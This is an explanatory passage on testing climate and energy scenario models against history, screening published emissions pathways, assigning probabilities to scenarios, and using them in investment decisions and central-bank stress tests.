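Net-zero pathways often need land for forests and energy crops, so it matters whether a model can predict what farmers will plant. *Evaluation of integrated assessment model hindcast experiments* (Snyder, Link and Calvin, 2017) re-examines a test of the land-use part of GCAM. The modellers had calibrated it with data from before 1990 and run it to 2010 using actual population and income. Snyder and colleagues compared the modelled area under nine crops with United Nations statistics.

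The world totals were close for most crops. To check whether regional errors cancelled out, Snyder and colleagues averaged the errors twice, with and without their signs. If GCAM gives one region 10,000 square kilometres too much wheat and another 10,000 too little, the average with signs is zero and the average without them is 10,000. The average without signs was larger for every crop. GCAM has to balance world supply and demand, so its world total can't be far off even if it puts the wheat in the wrong countries.

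GCAM also tended to get the direction of change wrong, with the area under maize or wheat projected to grow in regions where it shrank, or the reverse. In the version that generally performed best, the typical error for every US crop except wheat was larger than the normal variation in the actual figures.

Land use is relatively easy to hindcast because a planting decision in GCAM lasts only one year. A power station lasts more than thirty years, so a mistake early in an energy hindcast can affect all the later results.

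Fujimori, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Global energy model hindcasting*, tested a global energy model against the years 1981 to 2010. The model reproduced total energy use, electricity, coal and biomass well. It reproduced oil and gas less well, possibly because of the modellers' assumptions about how strongly buyers respond to prices. The fit also varied by region and was generally worse in poor countries than in rich ones. This is a serious weakness for scenarios to 2050, in which poorer countries account for most of the growth in energy demand.

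The results also improved near 2005, the model's base year. Modellers adjust a model until it matches its base year, so a good fit around 2005 is hardly independent evidence.

### Did Britain build the cheapest power system?

Half of the 30 integrated assessment models behind the IPCC's fifth assessment minimise costs. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) modelled Britain's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 to see how closely a real country follows a least-cost path. The model used actual demand and, as far as records allowed, actual costs. Any difference between its results and what happened should therefore come mostly from the assumption that a country builds whatever is cheapest.

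At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, the actual system cost 16 percent more than the cheapest one. When Trutnevyte varied the uncertain inputs in 500 runs, the gap ranged from 13 to 23 percent. At a discount rate of 8 percent, it ranged from 9 to 17 percent. Up to 2004, the gap was only about 5 percent in most runs.

The model's mix of power stations differed from the real one more than its cost did. In the 1990s, British companies rushed to build gas plants. The model built fewer of them and more coal and nuclear plants, because it assumes perfect foresight and so accounted for the rise in gas prices after 2000, which investors in 1992 didn't know was coming. The regulator also wanted new companies to compete with the dominant coal generators, so it let regional electricity companies pass the cost of contracts with new gas plants on to customers, despite evidence that these plants could be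 more expensive than the ones they replaced.

The model treats that decision as waste, although the government got more competition in return. The model also puts no price on air pollution and leaves out the climate policies that brought in wind farms after 2005. Part of the extra 9 to 23 percent therefore paid for things the model doesn't count, so only the rest of the gap could be evidence that people ignore costs.

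Trutnevyte also generated 500 systems that cost up to 23 percent more than the cheapest. Across these systems, the capacity of technologies such as coal, gas and nuclear power each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts, in a country with under 100 gigawatts in total. A planner can therefore put some trust in a cost-minimising model's total cost, but much less in its mix of plants.

The actual system fell within the range of these alternatives. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Trutnevyte set the 23 percent limit at the largest gap found in the earlier runs, so the range was bound to include the actual cost.

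### Predicting American growth from 1920

Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, tested the part of DICE that predicts economic growth. This part relies on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. DICE assumes that this productivity keeps growing, but at a slowly declining rate.

Economic growth strongly affects the social cost of carbon, because economists usually discount future damage more heavily if they expect future people to be richer. Under one common set of assumptions, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today if consumption grows by 1 percent a year, and about 70 cents if it grows by 2 percent.

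Millner and McDermott fitted the growth model to American data from 1870 to 1920, then used it to predict output up to 2010, with the actual size of the workforce as an input. The model matched the first fifty years well but badly underestimated growth after the Second World War. When they repeated the exercise from other starting years, actual growth fell outside the model's 95 percent range in most of the 30-year forecasts. The 50-year forecasts were poor before the war and good after it, so a test on only the last sixty years of data would have made the model look reliable.

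The test covers one country and one growth model. It provides little evidence about how well process-based IAMs represent energy, but growth figures were also the largest source of error in the IPCC's baselines.

The study also shows why calibration is a weak test. Anyone who had checked the model only against the data used to fit it would have approved it in 1920. Some rival cost-benefit models, such as PAGE and FUND, take growth from outside scenarios, so nobody can test them this way.

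### How the outcome leaks into a hindcast

A modeller who runs a hindcast already knows what happened, and that knowledge can enter the test in several ways.

Hindsight enters a historical test most obviously through the inputs. A model with perfect foresight that receives actual gas prices for 1990 to 2014 uses prices from the last period to make choices in the first. Calibration can introduce hindsight too, as with the 2005 base year in Fujimori and colleagues' test. Hindsight can also shape the model itself. Someone who builds a model today and runs it from 2000 will include cheap solar panels and shale gas, which a modeller in 2000 might have left out. Trutnevyte reduced this problem by taking the list of technologies from studies published in the early 1990s.

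Repeated testing also leaks information from the historical record into a model, though less obviously. In several of the hindcasts that Wilson and colleagues review, the modellers changed their assumptions afterwards to bring the results closer to the record. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the revised model needs a new test on other data because it has been adjusted to match the data used in the first test.

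Using actual outcomes as inputs can make a model match history less closely. Snyder and colleagues compared GCAM runs that used actual crop yields with runs that used only a trend from 1961 to 1990. The runs with actual yields generally did worse. One likely reason is that the simulated farmers in those runs knew the harvest before planting and overreacted to it. Perfect foresight of gas prices similarly moved the British model's results away from what investors actually built.

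The cleanest test is to rerun a version of the model saved at the start of the test period. If none exists, researchers can at least restrict the model to data available on that date, as the Oxford group's back-test of learning curves did for costs.

### Tests that don't need a rerun

Modelers can also compare projections with historical patterns, which is a looser check. For example, households switch from wood and dung to electricity as their incomes rise, and technologies that eventually grow very large tend to take longer to spread. Wilson and colleagues report that IAM projections broadly follow such patterns. This check rules out some absurd results, but models that disagree about almost everything else could pass it.

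A simple model can show whether the basic idea behind a complex one makes sense. SIMPLE, a model of world agriculture, contains only a few biological and economic relationships, yet it reproduced the main trends in cropland, harvests, yields and prices from 1961 to 2006. That gives some support to the larger IAMs built on the same ideas, but it doesn't test their other parts.

Modellers have compared their models with one another since 1976. The most useful comparisons for a reader of scenarios are diagnostic runs, in which every team applies the same carbon price. A typical indicator is:

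relative abatement = (emissions without the carbon price − emissions with it) ÷ emissions without it

Suppose two models both have emissions of 50 billion tonnes in 2050 without a carbon price. If a price of $100 cuts them to 20 billion in one model and 35 billion in the other, relative abatement is 60 percent in the first and 30 percent in the second. Other indicators measure how much of the cut comes from using less energy and how much from cleaner energy. Together, these indicators characterise a model, so a bank that knows them can tell whether a high carbon price reflects a strict target or a model in which emissions respond weakly to the price.

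Comparing models with each other can't show which one is right. It can even create false agreement, because a team whose results differ from the rest may adjust its model to match, or the organisers may exclude those results as outliers.

In a sensitivity analysis, modellers change the inputs of one model to see how the results respond. Many studies change one input at a time, which can be misleading. Suppose gas power costs $80 per megawatt-hour and solar power with batteries costs $95. Cheaper panels would save $10 and cheaper batteries another $10. If the modeller tries each change separately, the model still builds gas, and neither input seems to matter. With both changes, solar with batteries costs $75 and the model builds it. Testing many combinations avoids this mistake but takes far more computing time.

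Even a thorough sensitivity analysis doesn't test the model's equations. DICE's growth model produced a range of forecasts starting from 1920, and that range still missed most of what followed.

### Screening published scenarios

A hindcast takes months of work on one model. Screening is much quicker and can cover hundreds of scenarios, but it only checks whether the first years of each scenario match what happened.

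The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, the modellers' own association, now publishes common rules for testing scenarios against history in *Scenario Evaluation Criteria* (Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026). According to the consortium's *Historical Vetting*, a scenario that disagrees with recorded data has failed, which means it "is or has become impossible". Its *Descriptions* require energy use and energy-related carbon dioxide to be within 20 percent of the record for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025, with some extra allowance for the pandemic. The rules also cover solar and wind capacity, crop yields and land use.

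*Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* applied an earlier version of these checks, mostly with a limit of 25 percent, to 1,595 scenarios, and only 347 passed. The table shows the checks for 2025.

| World total in 2025 | Reference value | Scenarios within the limits | Scenarios outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy and industry | 39.4 billion tonnes | 1,406 | 140 |
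| Final energy | 443 exajoules | 1,511 | 20 |
| Coal | 200 exajoules | 572 | 966 |
| Gas | 165 exajoules | 1,387 | 151 |
| Oil | 198 exajoules | 1,462 | 76 |
| Nuclear | 9 exajoules | 840 | 698 |

At least 777 scenarios had about the right carbon dioxide emissions despite having the wrong amount of coal. As with GCAM's crops, the total was close even though parts of it were wrong. Most scenarios that failed on coal probably had too little of it, because they assumed governments would start cutting emissions sharply in about 2020.

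The coal check may have been too strict. Its 2025 reference value is an extrapolation that is a quarter higher than the 2020 figure. If coal use in 2025 was actually 180 exajoules, the lower limit should have been 135 instead of 150, and some scenarios may have wrongly failed.

Newer scenarios didn't pass more often than older ones. Of the 1,256 scenarios the IPCC used in its last assessment, 293 (23 percent) passed, compared with 54 (16 percent) of the 339 added since. Some of the newer ones may have failed only because some figures weren't reported, but a recent publication date doesn't guarantee recent data.

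A scenario's failure in the screening is also weak evidence against the model that produced it. Only 8 of the 268 MESSAGEix scenarios in the IPCC's collection passed, but all seven that the same family of models produced for the NGFS did. All 21 of the NGFS's current scenarios passed, including Net Zero 2050, in which solar and wind supply about half of the world's electricity by 2030. The historical check stops at 2025, so a scenario can pass it and be badly out of date two years later.

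### From 347 scenarios to 162

Riahi and colleagues next looked for results that seemed infeasible or unsustainable. A nuclear plant takes at least five years to plan and build, so one that nobody had announced by 2025 won't be running in 2030. They therefore flagged scenarios with more than 507 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2030 as a major concern. They also flagged scenarios that use more than 245 exajoules of bioenergy a year, because growing that much could displace food crops or forests. Removing every scenario with a major concern left 162.

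The IAM Consortium's *Summary* says that going beyond the feasibility limits is "not strictly impossible". Scenario Compass' *Guided Exploration*, an introduction to the website that hosts the collection, calls the limits expert judgments on which scientists disagree, and lets users choose their own. The choice greatly affects how many scenarios pass. Riahi and colleagues also defined a stricter set of limits, and only 252 of the original 1,595 scenarios meet its limit for solar capacity.

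Some of the limits they did apply are very loose. A scenario avoids a major concern if it has between 2,683 and 10,896 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The IEA PVPS counted just under 3,000 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025. Other statistics give lower totals because they measure capacity after conversion to alternating current, but even by those counts, solar growth would almost stop in a scenario near the bottom of the allowed range.

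| Warming, best estimate unless stated | Scenarios | Cut in greenhouse gases by 2035, from 2019 | Cut by 2050 | Net-zero carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak below 1.7 °C, back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 3 | 60% | 89% | 2050 |
| Peak below 1.7 °C, not back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 2 | 58% | 85% | 2066 |
| Likely below 2 °C, back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 5 | 45% | 68% | 2062 |
| Likely below 2 °C, not back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 37 | 47% | 73% | 2070 |
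| Below 2 °C | 28 | 39% | 65% | 2080 |

The figures are medians, and the other 87 scenarios exceed 2 °C. Riahi and colleagues derive their main benchmark from the lowest group. In this benchmark, emissions fall by around 60 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2050, and carbon dioxide reaches net zero around 2050. They conclude that keeping warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot is no longer feasible, but that returning to 1.5 °C this century after a peak of about 1.7 °C remains possible.

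Very few scenarios support the second half of that conclusion. "Possible" here means that a model found a path within the chosen limits. Those limits cover how fast the world builds certain technologies, but not how fast it closes coal plants or scraps petrol cars. If emissions in 2026 are still at their 2019 level, a 60 percent cut by 2035 means they must fall almost 10 percent a year for nine years, about twice the drop in energy emissions during the pandemic.

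Combining the most convenient end of each range is also a mistake. Among scenarios with similar warming, those with more oil and gas in the energy mix also include more carbon capture, so an oil company that cites the highest oil use and the lowest carbon capture describes a pathway that no model produced.

Screening also can't add futures that nobody has modelled. *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025* (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scenarios in the collection still follow storylines close to SSP1 (sustainable development) and SSP2 (middle of the road). A world of hostile trading blocs gets little attention, however plausible it seems after the events of 2026.

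### Comparing projected growth with past growth

Researchers can't check a scenario's years after 2030 against lists of planned projects, so they ask whether any technology has ever grown as fast as the scenario requires. The answer depends on how they measure growth. If solar power rises from 1 to 2 percent of electricity supply in a year, it has grown by 100 percent but gained only one percentage point. If it later rises from 20 to 22 percent in a year, it has grown by 10 percent but gained two points. The same scenario can therefore look slower than history when growth is measured in percent and faster when it is measured in percentage points.

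This may be why studies disagree. Earlier work cited by Wilson and colleagues found that the fastest growth in IAM scenarios was broadly in line with the fastest on record, even under strict climate policy. Aleh Cherp and colleagues were more sceptical in 2021. They fitted S-shaped curves to the growth of wind and solar power in individual countries and measured the maximum growth rate as a share of each country's electricity supply. The typical maximum was 0.8 percentage points a year for onshore wind and 0.6 for solar. Half of the 1.5 °C scenarios required solar to grow by more than 1.4 points a year worldwide, and a quarter required more than 3.3. Countries that adopted the technologies later hadn't reached higher maximum rates than the pioneers.

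However, past growth may not limit future growth, and solar power has since provided some evidence of this. If the 698 gigawatts installed in 2025 run for the equivalent of about 1,000 hours a year at full output, they will generate roughly 700 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2 percent of the world's electricity. That is around three times the typical national maximum that Cherp and colleagues found, and more than what half of the 1.5 °C scenarios required. One record year doesn't show that such growth can continue, especially as much of it took place in China, but a ceiling based on the data available in 2021 would have been too low.

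Past growth is probably a better guide for large plants that need pipelines and permits. For carbon capture and storage, the IAM Consortium takes its ceiling from a 2024 estimate by Kazlou and colleagues, who assumed that companies double their current plans and that 45 percent of projects fail. The ceiling is 370 million tonnes a year in 2030 and 4.3 billion in 2040. Reaching it would still require growth of 28 percent a year for a decade, in an industry that has repeatedly missed its targets.

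When a technology has almost no history, researchers have to estimate its growth from the history of another technology. The consortium's ceiling for direct air capture, 4.9 billion tonnes a year by 2050, is based on the assumption that the technology could spread as quickly as the fastest precedents, such as solar panels. If its growth is closer to that of carbon capture at power stations so far, the ceiling should be far lower.

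## Can scenarios be given probabilities, and how should an investor use them?

Checking scenarios against history can rule some of them out, but it doesn't show how likely the others are. An investor needs some view of those likelihoods. Suppose a power plant is worth $300 million in STEPS and nothing in the NZE, and these are the only two possible futures. The plant is worth $270 million today if the NZE has a 10 percent chance, and $150 million if it has a 50 percent chance. The IEA gives no probability for either scenario.

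### The dispute over probabilities

The developers of the SRES scenarios of 2000 refused to say how likely each one was. The IPCC then used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100, raising its upper figure from 3.5 °C. In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users without probabilities would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Two other researchers gave every scenario equal weight that year and calculated a 90 percent range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C, while another team used a different method and got 1.1 to 4.5 °C, according to IPCC (2007).

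Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replying for the SRES team in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. They said societies differ fundamentally from the systems natural scientists study, partly because people react to forecasts, which can change the outcome. Their critics answered that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for things they can't measure.

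Schneider was right that people who use scenarios make assumptions about how likely they are, even if they never state a probability. Anyone who lends money to a coal plant for thirty years, for example, has taken a view on climate policy. But Grubler and Nakicenovic were right that such a probability is a judgment, not a measurement, so two careful people can reach different ones.

The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) notes that a single scenario is one exact path, and the chance that the world will follow it exactly is zero. Probabilities make sense only for ranges, such as oil demand of 80 to 100 million barrels a day in 2050. An investor can therefore ask how likely an outcome near STEPS is, rather than how likely STEPS itself is, but has to say what counts as near.

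Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, compromised by assigning probabilities within each SRES storyline but not to the storylines themselves. It is hard to say how likely further globalisation is, but easier to say how fast the economy would probably grow if it happened. For each storyline, they drew inputs such as income growth and oil resources at random from ranges that fitted it. Without climate policy, total emissions over the century ranged from about 2,900 to 9,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A user who wanted a single distribution had to supply probabilities for the storylines.

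Detailed storylines can also mislead. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who developed this argument with David Keith in 2008, thinks scenarios often make people overconfident instead of broadening their view as intended. "A Gulf war leads Asian governments to subsidise electric cars, and oil demand halves by 2045" sounds more convincing than "oil demand halves by 2045", but it can't be more likely, because it is only one of many ways demand could halve.

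Overconfidence is common. In laboratory studies cited by the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, people gave ranges for quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value should have fallen outside their widest range 2 percent of the time, but it fell outside 5 to 50 percent of the time. These studies didn't test storylines, so they don't show that scenarios make overconfidence worse.

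### Why counting scenarios doesn't work

The share of scenarios that keep warming below 2 °C depends on which scenarios researchers choose to run, so it can't be read as a probability. Of the 162 scenarios that passed the screening in the previous section, 75, or 46 percent, stay below 2 °C. If a research programme paid for 75 more scenarios of that kind, the share would rise to 63 percent without any change in the world.

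The share mostly reflects what researchers chose to study. Governments and the IPCC ask how to meet climate targets, so modellers publish many scenarios that meet them. The scenarios also aren't independent, because a few models produce most of them. *Smith and Stern on uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy* (Curry, 2011) quotes two researchers who call it "misplaced concreteness" to insist on deriving real-world probabilities from the diversity of model runs.

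### Error bands from past forecasts

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, derived probabilities from the past errors of EIA projections. For each of 18 quantities, such as gas prices and electricity sales in the United States, they calculated how far past projections had missed one year ahead, two years ahead and so on. They then drew a bell curve of matching width around each new projection.

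Suppose projections of electricity sales made ten years ahead have typically missed by 10 percent, and the new projection is 5,000 terawatt-hours. Sales then have about a two-in-three chance of being between 4,500 and 5,500, and a 95 percent chance of being between 4,000 and 6,000. For prices, the method uses ratios instead, because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100 percent.

The researchers set up the method with data up to 2002 and tested it on the outlooks published from 2003 to 2014. The method described the uncertainty better than the EIA's own scenarios for almost every quantity. The range between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios had contained the actual figure only 14 percent of the time, so a company that tested its plans against those scenarios alone would usually have faced figures outside the range it had tested.

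Kaack and colleagues also tried shifting the projections to correct for the direction of past errors, but this made the projections less accurate for most quantities. A forecaster who was too high in one decade may be too low in the next, so a user should widen the range before moving its centre.

The method is based on only about thirty outlooks and was tested no more than twelve years ahead, while 2050 is 24 years away. It also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and it works only for projections that people can reasonably treat as forecasts. Past "errors" in the NZE would mostly measure how far governments had failed to follow it.

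### Forecasts of growth, warming and policy

Several groups have recently published longer-term probabilistic forecasts. Jakhmola and colleagues combine machine learning with many random runs of a model based on how wind and solar power have grown in individual countries. They find long periods of fairly steady growth, interrupted by bursts. In their central projections, wind and solar grow about as fast as in the IPCC's pathways for 2 °C, but too slowly for 1.5 °C, according to Chalmers' *Computational "time machine" shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*.

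The Oxford group that fitted growth curves to 120 technologies expects much faster solar growth. Either group's probabilities are only as reliable as its choice of historical examples.

*Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026) uses two methods to estimate how likely different climate policies are. One converts the spread of economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon into a spread of policies, since a higher estimate justifies faster emission cuts. Governments do less than economists recommend, so the researchers then shift the whole spread towards weaker policy. The other method, maximum entropy, chooses the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond what is known. If one knew only that a carbon price would be between $0 and $100, the method would treat every price in that range as equally likely.

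Their median warming in 2100 is 2.8 to 2.9 °C, with a 35 to 40 percent chance of more than 3 °C. They consider the heating in RCP8.5 unlikely but still worth including in stress tests. The results hold up under different modelling choices, but the downward shift assumes that governments will fall short of economists' advice much as they have so far.

Expert surveys have produced more hopeful results. The Inevitable Policy Response, a forecasting consortium, surveyed 375 specialists for its 2026 forecast. The investor network PRI (2026) commissioned the forecast and published it in February. The specialists expect the world economy to reach net zero this century, which would probably limit warming to around 2 °C. IPE (2026), a pensions magazine, reports that they also expect low-carbon technology to exceed 90 percent in energy, transport and industry in most G20 countries by 2050.

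That is 0.8 to 0.9 °C below the median of Rebonato and colleagues, although both forecasts appeared in the first half of 2026. People who work on the energy transition may be more optimistic about it than others. Their views also change quickly: respondents had become more pessimistic in the 2025 survey, but a year later they expected net zero five years sooner in six emerging economies, including India and Brazil. An investor should treat the survey as one informed opinion and check whether a decision would change at 2.8 °C.

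### A break-even carbon price

For a single project, it can be easier to calculate the carbon price at which it breaks even and then ask whether the price is likely to be higher. For equipment that captures carbon dioxide:

break-even carbon price = (*a* × construction cost + yearly running cost) ÷ tonnes captured per year

As in the levelised cost, *a* spreads the construction cost over the equipment's life. Suppose a European cement works can install a capture unit for $430 million. The unit would run from 2036 to 2050, capture 1 million tonnes of CO2 a year and cost $50 million a year to run, including storage. At a cost of capital of 8 percent, *a* is 0.117, so construction costs about $50 a tonne. Adding the running cost of $50 a tonne gives a break-even carbon price of about $100.

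The table compares this with three carbon price paths from the IEA's 2025 documentation, interpolated linearly between the published years. The third column gives the constant price that would be worth as much to the owner as the rising price.

| Price path | Carbon price, 2036 to 2050 | Equivalent constant price | Value of the project, million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | $87 throughout | $87 | −113 |
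| STEPS | $90 rising to $174 | $113 | +107 |
| NZE | $185 rising to $250 | $211 | +946 |

The owner can use this table without exact probabilities. If only the CPS and STEPS prices are possible, building pays on average unless the CPS price is at least about as likely as the STEPS price. If the NZE price has a 10 percent chance, building pays on average even when the CPS price has an 86 percent chance. Nearly all the expected gain then comes from the NZE price, which is not a good reason to build for a company that doubts the NZE will ever happen.

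In STEPS, the carbon price stays below $100 until 2041. If the owner borrows the full cost and repays it in equal instalments, the unit falls short by $8 million to $11 million a year for the first five years. The project is profitable over its life, but a company without other income could still default.

The example keeps the running cost the same on all three paths. In a real assessment, the owner should also use each scenario's own energy prices, because capture equipment uses a lot of energy.

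### Choosing without agreed probabilities

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) calls the usual method "predict-then-act", in which analysts agree on probabilities and then pick the option with the best average result. This works well when the probabilities are solid. When experts can't agree on them, or even on the right model, the paper recommends starting from the options. Analysts test each option under many scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for a cheap way to protect against them. Finally, they ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision.

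Besides building or not building, the cement company might be able to spend $20 million to reserve land and a pipeline connection, wait two years, and build only if the price path looks good enough. The next table assumes that the company knows the path by then, that the unit still runs for fifteen years, and that prices stay at their 2050 level after that year. An option's regret is how much less it is worth than the best option in the same scenario.

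| Value, million dollars | CPS | STEPS | NZE | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −113 | +107 | +946 | 113 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 946 |
| Reserve the site and decide in two years | −20 | +147 | +856 | 90 |

Reserving the site has the smallest maximum regret, so it does tolerably well in every scenario. In STEPS it beats building at once, because the delay replaces two years of low prices at the start with two years of high prices at the end.

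The weak point is the assumption that the company will know the price path after two years. The CPS and STEPS prices in Europe are within $5 of each other until 2040, so the company would learn very little from watching the carbon price. It would have to watch for changes in the law instead, such as new limits on the supply of permits. If it learned nothing in two years, it would have spent $20 million and still have the same decision to make.

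This approach still requires judgment. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts choose the models, the range of inputs and the options, and that a critical reader should ask what they left out. If the table included only the CPS and STEPS, for instance, never building would look like a fairly small mistake.

### Stress tests at central banks

Supervisors use the NGFS scenarios to ask whether banks could withstand a bad outcome, which is a different question from what a loan is worth on average. Typically, a supervisor gives banks a scenario's carbon prices, energy prices, GDP and interest rates. Each bank then estimates how its borrowers' profits would change and how many more of them would default. For each loan:

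expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × size of the loan

If a high carbon price raises a cement company's probability of defaulting from 2 to 6 percent, and the bank would lose 40 percent of a $100 million loan in a default, the expected loss rises from $0.8 million to $2.4 million. The bank adds up these expected losses across all its loans and compares the total with its capital.

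A supervisor who requires extra capital against a scenario has judged it likely enough to justify the cost, even if nobody has written down a probability.

Besides Net Zero 2050 and Current Policies, NGFS (2025) highlights the Fragmented World scenario, in which countries with net-zero targets act late and achieve only about 80 percent of their goals, while other countries keep their current policies. Warming reaches about 2.4 °C by 2100. The scenario is a demanding test because borrowers face losses from both climate policy and climate damage.

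Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS Scenarios Represent Progress on Climate Risk Implications for Financial Institutions* welcomes the much higher damage estimates in the current set, 15 percent of world GDP by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100, but argues that they are still far too low. If the economy would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, a 30 percent loss would still leave it more than six times its present size in 2100, in a world 3 °C warmer. The think tank blames the assumption that damage increases smoothly with temperature, the reliance on data from the past forty years, and the omission of tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation.

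It also calls it "very surprising" that oil prices rise in every NGFS scenario, even when demand falls sharply. That criticism is only partly fair, because REMIND-MAgPIE's oil price includes the carbon tax. A bank estimating what an oil producer would earn should subtract the tax first.

The NGFS has responded indirectly to the point about tipping points. In its November 2025 notes, it says it doesn't model them explicitly because their effects are very uncertain and often take centuries. It adds that the underlying climate models do represent processes such as the Atlantic circulation, and it offers a version of Current Policies in which the climate responds more strongly to emissions. It also tells users to consider more severe outcomes themselves. The long timescale is a good reason to leave most sea-level rise from melting ice sheets out of a test that ends in 2050. Uncertainty is a weaker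 reason, since stress tests are meant to examine severe events that may never happen.

The damage estimates rest on a paper that *Nature* retracted in December 2025. NGFS had warned users that August that the paper had drawn criticism in the journal. Banks that used the estimates should redo their calculations of climate damage. The scenarios' carbon prices and energy mixes don't depend on the paper, except in the runs that include climate damage.
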